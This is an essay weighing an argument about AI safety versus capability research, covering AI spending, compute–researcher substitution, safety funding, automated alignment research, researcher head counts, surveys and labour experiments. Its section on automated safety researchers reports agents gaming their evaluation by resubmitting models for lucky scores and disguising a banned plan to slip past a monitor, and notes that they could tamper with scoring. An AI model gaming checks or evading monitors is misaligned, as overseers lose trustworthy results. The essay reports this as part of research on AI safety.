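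For the largest companies, Lichtenberg is probably right. An extra quarter of a percentage point on \$100 billion of debt costs \$250 million a year, and the five companies spend that much in less than three hours. Lenders' opinion of AI can cost a borrower far more. *Fed Weighs Rate Rise as AI Boom Strains Markets and Inflation Persists*, a newspaper column reposted by HeadTopics, reports that the premium over the usual market rate rose by several percentage points for the riskiest AI borrowers but by only tenths of a point for the giants. At four extra points, a company borrowing \$10 billion pays \$400 million more a year.

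Share prices fell hard in November 2026. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was about 17% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). The losses fell mostly on chipmakers and "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to build data centres and rent out the computing power. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *黃仁勳復職也沒用？* reported that Nvidia fell by more than 25% over the month and the neocloud Nebius by 45%, while Amazon and Meta were roughly flat.

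According to UBS, the neoclouds, which investors punished, account for about 8% of AI capital spending, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together account for 80%. If every neocloud stopped building in 2027 and nobody took over their projects, UBS's forecast would fall from \$1.4 trillion to about \$1.3 trillion, still well above the 2026 figure.

A larger fall would require the giants to change their plans. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of them to announce a cut within six months. Their customers seemed more confident. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed at large American companies planned to cut AI budgets, but those interviews took place between May and July, before the sell-off. UBS says it would reconsider its forecast if AI developers' revenue growth slowed meaningfully,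 if bigger investments stopped producing better systems, or if more efficient algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 8% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). That report bears on UBS's first condition, though one report of that kind doesn't amount to a slowdown.

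Shortages may limit AI sooner than money does. According to Moody's, buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028. Connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European cities. A recession would do little to shorten these waits at first, and faster economic growth might lengthen them.

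AI also affects the economy. By some estimates, it has contributed a third of American GDP growth, according to the column on HeadTopics. So if AI and GDP rise together in the late 2020s, that would not by itself show that growth drives AI. AI's contribution to GDP also makes Epiphany's contrast between people and the economy harder to maintain. AI capital spending has a very large influence, but a few boards of directors decide on most of it, and Yudkowsky's conscientious person has no more control over it than over GDP.

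### Researchers and computing power

Whether researchers or computing power matter more depends on how easily one can replace the other. A simple formula for the speed of progress, with weights chosen for illustration, is

$$\text{progress} = \text{researchers}^{0.3} \times \text{computing}^{0.7}$$

If a company's computing power doubles and half its researchers leave, its progress is still 32% faster ($0.5^{0.3} \times 2^{0.7} = 1.32$). About four fifths of the researchers would have to leave for progress to stay at its old speed.

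The result depends heavily on the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives mental work a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of American R&D spending. With the weights reversed, the same departures slow progress by 24%. AI companies spend a far larger share of their money on computing than an average laboratory does, so 0.7 may be too high for them, but economists haven't settled on a figure.

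The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 1% more of it per researcher, $\sigma$ is 1, as in the formula above. A higher value means that companies can easily use one in place of the other. At zero, the two are strict complements, like left and right shoes, and whichever is in shorter supply determines the total. The general formula is

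$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is computing power, $L$ is research labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. It gives these changes in progress when computing doubles and half the researchers leave, starting from a balanced position:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Researchers' weight 0.3 | Researchers' weight 0.7 |
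|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | +47% | −13% |
| 1 | +32% | −24% |
| 0.5 | +5% | −35% |
| 0 | −50% | −50% |

The value of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who made what they describe as the first estimate for leading AI companies. They collected head counts, wages, computing prices and computing use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing, then

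$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing. The price fell enormously compared with wages, and computing per employee rose by more than enough to offset it. That gives $\sigma = 2.58$, so the two look like close substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of its raw computing power. This may be the more relevant measure because researchers have to test an idea at close to the size of the largest models to know whether it works on them, and those models keep growing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model takes a thousand times as much of it to train, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive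 relative to wages, which is what companies do when they can't easily replace an input with labor. In this version the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are strict complements.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as a unit of computing. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first version is backed by better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

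The second has a serious weakness of its own. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing used for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts the same series of numbers on both sides of the equation, because they control for training computing. Even if head counts had moved at random, the regression would have produced a $\sigma$ of about zero and a close fit.

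The first estimate, 2.58, is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. Neither is clearly different from 1, and the second is below 1, which would make researchers and computing complements. The 2.58 estimate also gives an odd result in the table's formula. With a weight of 0.3 on researchers, a company that doubled its computing and dismissed every researcher would make progress 12% faster than before. That might one day be true of a company with automated researchers, but it wasn't true of any company in the data.

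In other models, the value of $\sigma$ is an assumption. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it at 1, and in its model the stock of computing grows faster than the number of scientists. If scientists were harder to replace than this value implies, the best plan might involve hiring more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many complementary tasks, some of which AI takes over. People can hold back the whole process while the share of tasks that only they can do is large, but less so as the technology improves and that share shrinks.

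Whitfill and Wu were interested in $\sigma$ because it affects whether AI systems that do research could set off an intelligence explosion without any new chips. They write the quality of algorithms as $A$ and its rate of improvement as

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ sets the scale, $\phi$ measures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and $\lambda$ is 1 or less and allows for some wasted effort when many people work in parallel. Better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips. If $\sigma$ is above 1, growth explodes when $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1, which is possible. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing limits what those researchers can do, and growth explodes only when $\phi$ alone is above 1. In that case a constant human staff could have set off the explosion without any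 help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Epiphany's claim depends partly on whether computing can replace researchers. If the two are strict complements and a company has them in balance, doubling only the number of researchers doesn't speed up progress, but losing half of them halves it. Researchers who want to slow capability work would then have more power by leaving than anyone could gain by recruiting them. A shortage of chips would slow the work just as much. If researchers and computing are close substitutes, a company with enough money can make up for a walkout by buying more computing.

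None of these estimates covers the exceptional people Epiphany had in mind. Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as interchangeable, and their head counts include salespeople and managers. The value of $\sigma$ could be very different for a hundred typical employees than for the ten with the best ideas.

### How economic shocks reach safety research

Epiphany's worry is that a recession would hurt safety research more than capability research. The nearest thing to a test came in 2022. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the Future Fund that February to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By September the fund had committed about \$160 million across all its causes. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some researchers lost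 money they had been counting on, and the bankruptcy estate later recovered some grants the fund had already paid.

In the same year, Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value. This reduced the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which they give away through Open Philanthropy, the source of much of the money for AI safety. The field's two largest sources of private money therefore shrank together. Capability research hardly paused, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

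This supports half of Epiphany's worry. Safety research proved more fragile, but because it relied on a few donors, not because of a recession. The American economy grew in 2022. Rising interest rates and falling cryptocurrency prices helped to expose FTX, but a jury later found that Bankman-Fried had committed fraud. Safety research can lose a large part of its income even in a year when GDP grows.

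In 2022 Bankman-Fried's businesses also invested about \$500 million in the AI company Anthropic, roughly three times everything the Future Fund had committed. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about \$1.3 billion.

By 2025 safety research had more sources of money, though the sums were small beside AI capital spending. Early that year Open Philanthropy offered about \$40 million for technical safety research, which the five largest spenders invest in AI about every 23 minutes, at the rate PYMNTS Intelligence calculates. The British government's AI Security Institute also started a £15 million fund with several partners.

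AI companies' success could soon provide far more funding. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about a quarter of the company and promised \$25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record \$93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, and investors briefly valued it at \$2 trillion, according to Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre*. If a thousandth of that value went to safety research, it would provide \$2 billion, fifty times Open Philanthropy's offer.

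Donors haven't said how much of this will go to safety, and a small field may struggle to spend it well. The money also depends on share prices. Anthropic's shares fell below their starting price within a week, before recovering. If AI valuations collapsed, safety and capability research would lose funding at about the same time, so the ratio of safety to capability funding might change little. The ratio could still fall if companies had cash reserves and charities did not, as in 2022. Donors who hold AI shares also have a financial reason to dislike safety work that would slow the companies down.

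This gives some support to owencb's 2013 suggestion that the effective altruism movement's growth depends partly on the economy. But that growth responded mainly to a few technology fortunes, which increasingly come from AI, the technology the donors are worried about.

### Safety research done by machines

More money helps only if somebody can do the research, and until recently that meant finding and training people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of it. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It covered ten ways in which AI systems fail to behave as people intend:

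- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flaw in how someone has specified the goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model and wrote a short paper describing it. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger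 model or see the test questions.

The score for each test was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 27% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

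The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a further test the agents didn't know about. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

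For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, and the people received \$150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about \$130, excluding the chips on which they trained the models, compared with \$1,200 for one person working eight hours.

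The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never learned how it scored, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores will be high partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The 28 people may also have been weaker or less motivated than the best researchers at AI companies.

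A second result is harder to reconcile with the view that human talent is decisive. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference, but both groups began by reading the same human-written literature. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing that survey reduced the share of the gap that agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy also built on a published technique. The agents were searching quickly through what human researchers had already discovered, more than they were replacing those researchers.

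Sharing results also seemed to help, though this too was a single run. When agents working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%.

Monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others they disguised a banned plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a confirmed attempt to cheat. They point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones could tamper with the scoring.

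All of this concerns problems for which people already had good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of safety research lacks such tests. It includes vague tasks, such as judging whether a collection of evidence shows that a new system is safe, where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would release a dangerous system while believing they had made it safe, which is worse than knowing they had failed.

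So computing power can now substitute for one kind of safety talent, the kind that searches for a fix once somebody has defined the problem and found a way to measure it. People still have to decide what to measure. If fixing measurable problems makes up 80% of safety work and agents do it instantly, the remaining 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job goes at most five times faster. People who can do the rest would become more valuable, because only their work would limit the pace. This makes Wei Dai's belief that safety was short of philosophical talent look more plausible than it did in 2013.

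Because agents are cheap, a charity that could once afford one researcher can now run a large search, and a company with a hundred thousand chips can run thousands of them. The company can just as well use the chips to make its systems more capable. Chen and colleagues expect capability research to benefit more easily from automation because it gets faster feedback. Their own agents learned within an hour whether a method had worked, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each test of a remedy would also take days.

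## Head counts, surveys and experiments on researchers' motives

Epiphany makes claims about how many safety researchers there are, whether they work together, and why someone chooses one job over another. These claims are easier to check than claims about serial depth or the curvature of utility.

### How many safety researchers there are

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. It covers only people who work at an organisation known for AI safety or on the safety team of a company such as Google DeepMind. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The analyst who made the count had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The analyst found 68 active technical organisations using web searches and an AI research assistant, then estimated from their websites how many of their staff worked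 on safety.

This method misses many people. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that academics often do safety work at institutions that don't use the label, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The list included ten people at the Berkeley centre, while the researcher put the number at about 18. The list also overcounts. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though a staff member there guessed that only a quarter of them did relevant work, and Apart Research appears twice on the technical list. The people left out probably outnumber those wrongly included, so the total is better read as a count of staff at organisations that call their work AI safety.

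Counting papers gives a different picture of the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University classified AI papers by subject and found that about 2% of those published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, broadly defined. An academic who writes one paper on making image recognition more reliable adds to that share, even if nobody would list them as safety staff.

No reliable new head count was available by the spring of 2026, but recruitment had grown quickly. Fellowship programmes, the usual way into technical safety research, expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year. If 80% of them stayed in the field, they would more than double its size. The 80% figure comes mainly from MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, so the average across programmes is probably lower. Many fellows are also junior and need supervision from experienced researchers,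 who are scarce. Some organisations have responded by hiring only people who can already work independently. The field can therefore attract far more talent than it can use, a possibility missing from Epiphany's argument.

### Epiphany's arithmetic with real numbers

Epiphany's united minority wins if it is larger than each of its rivals. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in mid-2025, and Google DeepMind had more. Neither company publishes how many of its staff do capability research. But if more than about a fifth of OpenAI's employees did, OpenAI had more capability researchers than there are technical safety researchers in the worldwide count. If the safety side also included everyone in policy and advocacy, the threshold would be about 37%.

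Many AI companies are smaller than the safety field, but that doesn't help the minority if the largest companies aren't. Epiphany's calculation also uses the number of researchers as a measure of progress, but a small team with good ideas and enough chips can beat a much larger one without them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly had only about 200 staff when it released models close to the frontier in early 2025.

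The safety field is also split among many organisations. The largest technical team on the list, at the British government's AI Security Institute, had about 50 people, or 8% of the total. The average organisation had nine. These organisations compete for staff and donors, but many publish their results and few would lose anything if another solved the problem first. They are therefore much less divided in their research than in hiring and fundraising, and research matters more for Epiphany's purpose.

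The list includes safety researchers inside AI companies, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or about 15% of the technical field. (Fifteen people would be only 0.5% of OpenAI's staff, so the list probably uses a narrow definition.) These researchers can study the most advanced systems and may persuade their employer to delay a release. But their employers decide what they can publish and how much computing power they get, and a discovery that makes a product more reliable also helps its maker compete. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may want the same outcome even though their companies are racing each other.

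The balance between safety and capability research is not clearly improving either. The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. One rough estimate, based partly on the number of machine-learning papers doubling about every two years, puts the growth of capability research at 30 to 40% a year. At 35%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would fall by a tenth each year and halve in a little over six years. In Wei Dai's example, safety effort had to grow faster than capability effort to finish in time. Capability effort appears to be growing faster instead, though papers are a poor measure of effort and the capability estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

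### When safety progress is really capability progress

Counting safety researchers is useful only if their work makes AI safer in ways that capability research wouldn't have anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of dozens of models, tested this for the benchmarks the field uses to measure its progress. It gave each model a capability score based on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

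A rank correlation expresses the similarity between the two orders as a number from −1 to 1:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. With five models, if the safety order is the same as the capability order except that the top two have swapped places, $\rho$ is 0.9. Someone who knew only how capable the models were could then predict almost the whole safety ranking.

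Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the computing power used in training. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability. A company can therefore train a larger model, score better on some "safety" tests and present this as a safety advance, the practice that gives the paper its name.

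On such tests, AI capital spending buys the improvement, and safety researchers may have little to do with it. Counting them would then overstate their influence. But a benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something important. A model that understands instructions better is less likely to do damage by misunderstanding them, which is a real gain in safety even if it would have come without a separate safety field. A particular technique can also work despite a correlation across models. Researchers might improve a model's honesty at a fixed level of capability, and the benefit could be hard to see among models that differ in size by a factor of a hundred.

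The paper proposes defining safety research by goals that can be empirically separated from general capability. This would make it easier to credit progress to the right people, but it would exclude work that helps with both safety and capability. Some later research followed this advice. MASK, a 2025 benchmark from a team with the same lead author, measures honesty separately from accuracy by eliciting a model's beliefs and then checking whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested also avoided much of the problem because they retrained the same small model each time, so their improvements could not have come from a larger model.

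### What AI researchers say they want

Epiphany and Yudkowsky both pictured capability researchers as mostly indifferent to the danger. The longest-running survey of AI researchers suggests that this is no longer true, if it ever was. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

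On average, respondents put the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at about 18%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in the previous round, and a quarter gave at least 25%. These estimates are weak evidence of the true risk, since there are no past cases to learn from. But they show that many people work in a field they believe has a substantial chance of ending in disaster. Knowing about the risk evidently isn't enough to make them leave, though Epiphany hoped it might be for the most altruistic.

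Researchers agree much more on safety research than on speed. In the same survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. When asked which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. If researchers' preferences decided the matter, the safety field would grow, but coordinated restraint would lack majority support.

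*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. It defined AI safety very broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions, which almost any engineer wants. A system that follows a reckless operator's intentions perfectly could still cause a catastrophe, so the 68% may include many people who don't share the concerns of the listed safety organisations.

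The newer survey shows a similar difference. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% in a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes this year. But Viliam_Bur's warning that altruists support different causes also applies to researchers who all say they want more safety.

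People who work on safety full-time are more pessimistic. Before a meeting of leaders in the field in February 2026, 59 participants gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. So recruiting from the wider AI community may bring in people who support the field's work without sharing its sense of urgency.

### Who answers the surveys

The newest round of the survey had a 10% response rate, so the answers could differ a lot from those the other 90% would have given. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. The commenter suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. In the newest round, about 51% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could therefore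 be anywhere from about 5%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, to about 95%, if all of them would have given at least 10%.

In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers that the survey team could compare responded at similar rates, which makes a large non-response bias less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because the team could compare things like career stage but not how worried people were before they received the invitation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also points out that respondents gave similar answers to four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction. This is a good reply to objections about the wording, but it doesn't address bias from people who never replied.

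The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the sample came. This is a serious gap for questions about influence, because a thousand academics who want AI to slow down may have less effect on its speed than fifty people who run the largest training projects.

Public alarm about AI grew sharply in 2026, so answers from December 2024 may be out of date. The more recent evidence comes from much smaller samples. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers, run by the news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 49% expected AI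 to be good for humanity in the long run. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together.

Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on a result of 40%, so the difference from the larger survey's 34% is too small to show that opinion had changed. The two surveys also asked different questions. Perhaps more surprisingly, the figure wasn't higher after such an eventful year.

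IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a broader panel of 272 experts whom MIT consulted in late 2025, including policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but their definition of a catastrophe included \$100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. They also placed competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, which is closer to the worry in the race models than to a worry about too few safety researchers.

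### Whether people accept less money for a good cause

Epiphany's hopes about smaller salaries and more gifted recruits are claims about how people choose jobs, but surveys record only what people say. Economists have tested similar claims in experiments that changed what applicants were told or what employers offered. None of these experiments involved AI researchers.

For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces, Elance and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some prospective workers, chosen at random, learned about the employer's socially responsible activities before they said how much pay they wanted. They asked for less than people who were offered the same work but not told about these activities. The most productive workers were willing to give up the most pay.

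This supports two of Epiphany's guesses, that a good cause lets an employer pay less and that it appeals especially to able people. But the jobs were brief, so workers who accepted a lower price lost only a few dollars, and none had to turn down a career. Someone who takes \$200,000 from a safety organisation when they could earn \$1 million elsewhere gives up \$800,000 every year. A preference that affects the price of an afternoon's work may not be strong enough to make people accept that loss.

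Any employer that can convince people it has a good purpose can also get a purpose discount. AI companies tell applicants that their systems will cure diseases, and Anthropic presents itself as a company founded for safety while building some of the most capable models. Someone who wants to protect humanity might therefore accept lower pay to do capability research. Altruism doesn't determine which side people join if both sides can appeal to it, whereas Epiphany assumed that altruists would recognise the right side and join it.

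### Whether money drives out public spirit

The reverse worry is that high pay attracts the wrong people, so a safety field with more money would end up with more careerists. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) tested whether higher pay has this effect in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, using a Mexican government programme hiring about 350 people to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. They randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. Applicants took tests of intelligence and personality and answered questions about their commitment to public service.

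The higher salary attracted more able applicants, whose current jobs also paid better, and there was no sign that they cared less about public service. People offered the higher wage were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept the job, and the extra money partly made up for the drawbacks of the most remote and difficult places.

Higher pay can still change who applies. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues ran an experiment when Zambia created a new community health worker job. Recruitment posters emphasised service to the community in some districts and a career in the health service in others, while the job and salary were the same everywhere. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, as critics of such incentives expect.

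But the people who got the jobs were no less public-spirited. The career posters drew some extra applicants who were less talented and cared less about helping others, but the selection panels rejected most of them. The posters also drew more talented applicants who were just as public-spirited, and the panels hired them. Once in post, they visited 29% more households than workers recruited through the community posters. In the areas they served, the share of underweight children fell by about a quarter.

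Applied to AI safety, this means that ambitious applicants do little harm if the people hiring can recognise talent. Many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so they can be selective, but they may not choose well, since even good assessment methods predict performance only moderately. It is also much easier to count household visits than to tell whether a piece of safety research has made a catastrophe less likely. An ambitious researcher can succeed by publishing good benchmark results, and *Safetywashing* gives reason to worry that such results may not reflect progress on safety.

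The Mexican programme raised pay by a third, and the Zambian one promised ordinary promotion, so we can't infer from either how a person's motives change when an employer offers a hundred times what they earn now, possibly in shares that lose value if the company slows down. The health workers' career prospects also improved if they served their patients well, whereas employees at an AI company may be promoted faster if they are less cautious. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that employees interviewed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, said AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution.

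### Whether cooperators can find one another

Epiphany's tenth of researchers had to be united as well as talented. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Talbot Page, Louis Putterman and Bulent Unel (2005) studied how people who want to cooperate can form a united group. In each round, each member of a four-person group received ten tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common account. Every token in the account paid 0.4 to each member, including its contributor.

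A contributor therefore gets back only 0.4 for each token, but the group gets 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each person earns 16, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If three people contribute all their tokens and the fourth keeps theirs, the fourth earns 22 and the others earn 12 each. Selfish players should contribute nothing, but in experiments with fixed groups, contributions usually start at about half of the tokens and then decline.

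In one version, participants could change groups every few rounds. They saw each other's average contributions and ranked the partners they wanted, and a computer grouped people who had ranked one another highly. Contributions averaged about 70% of the tokens, compared with 38% when the groups stayed fixed. Generous people ended up together, and some selfish participants contributed more to join them.

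This is the best experimental support for Epiphany's view that altruists gain more from one another than selfish people do. It also partly answers Viliam_Bur, because the participants needed to see who contributed and to be free to choose, but didn't need to be better organised or less interested in status than other people.

Everyone in the laboratory could see how many tokens a person had given, while a researcher's contribution to AI safety may stay unclear for decades. People who profess the right sentiments without helping would also be harder to exclude from AI safety, which was one of Viliam_Bur's complaints about applause lights. The participants also played for small sums, and nobody could offer the most generous of them a fortune to leave.

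A more important difference is that each group in the experiment kept the benefits of its own cooperation. If four selfish people ended up together, the four generous people were no worse off. With dangerous AI, a careless group can cause a disaster that also harms careful groups. Choosing good partners helps safety researchers do more research, but it doesn't make the people they left behind more careful. It may make them less careful, because a company whose most cautious employees all leave to work together loses the people most likely to object to its plans.

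### The contest for AI researchers in 2025

Meta's job offers in the summer of 2025 tested AI researchers' motives with larger sums than an economist running an experiment could afford. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unhappy with the company's models and began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of \$100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, at least eight OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new group's chief scientist. Another of the eight, Lucas Beyer, denied that he and the two colleagues who moved with him had received such a bonus.

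Some offers were larger still. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly turned down about \$125 million over four years and then accepted about \$250 million. The second offer was more than six times what Open Philanthropy offered to the whole field of technical safety research that year. Researchers' willingness to accept lower salaries couldn't plausibly close a gap that large, so safety organisations have to rely on people who aren't choosing mainly by pay.

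Some AI researchers have turned down very large offers. Meta approached more than a dozen employees of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and reportedly offered one of them over \$1 billion over several years. All of them refused at first, but Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta that October. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many of his employees had also turned Meta down. He said he would not match its offers to individuals because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Mark Zuckerberg hadn't happened to pick. A few of Meta's new recruits left within weeks, some to return to OpenAI.

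Wider data on job changes are consistent with this. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment records, reported in 2025 that 80% of the staff Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction.

Employment records don't show whether Anthropic's employees stayed out of conviction or for the money. Google DeepMind, which was not founded on a safety mission, kept almost as large a share of its staff, so Anthropic's mission may not explain why so many stayed. Anthropic's employees also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at \$61.5 billion in March 2025 and at \$183 billion in September. Ignoring dilution, someone with shares worth \$5 million in March would have gained nearly \$10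 million by September without changing jobs.

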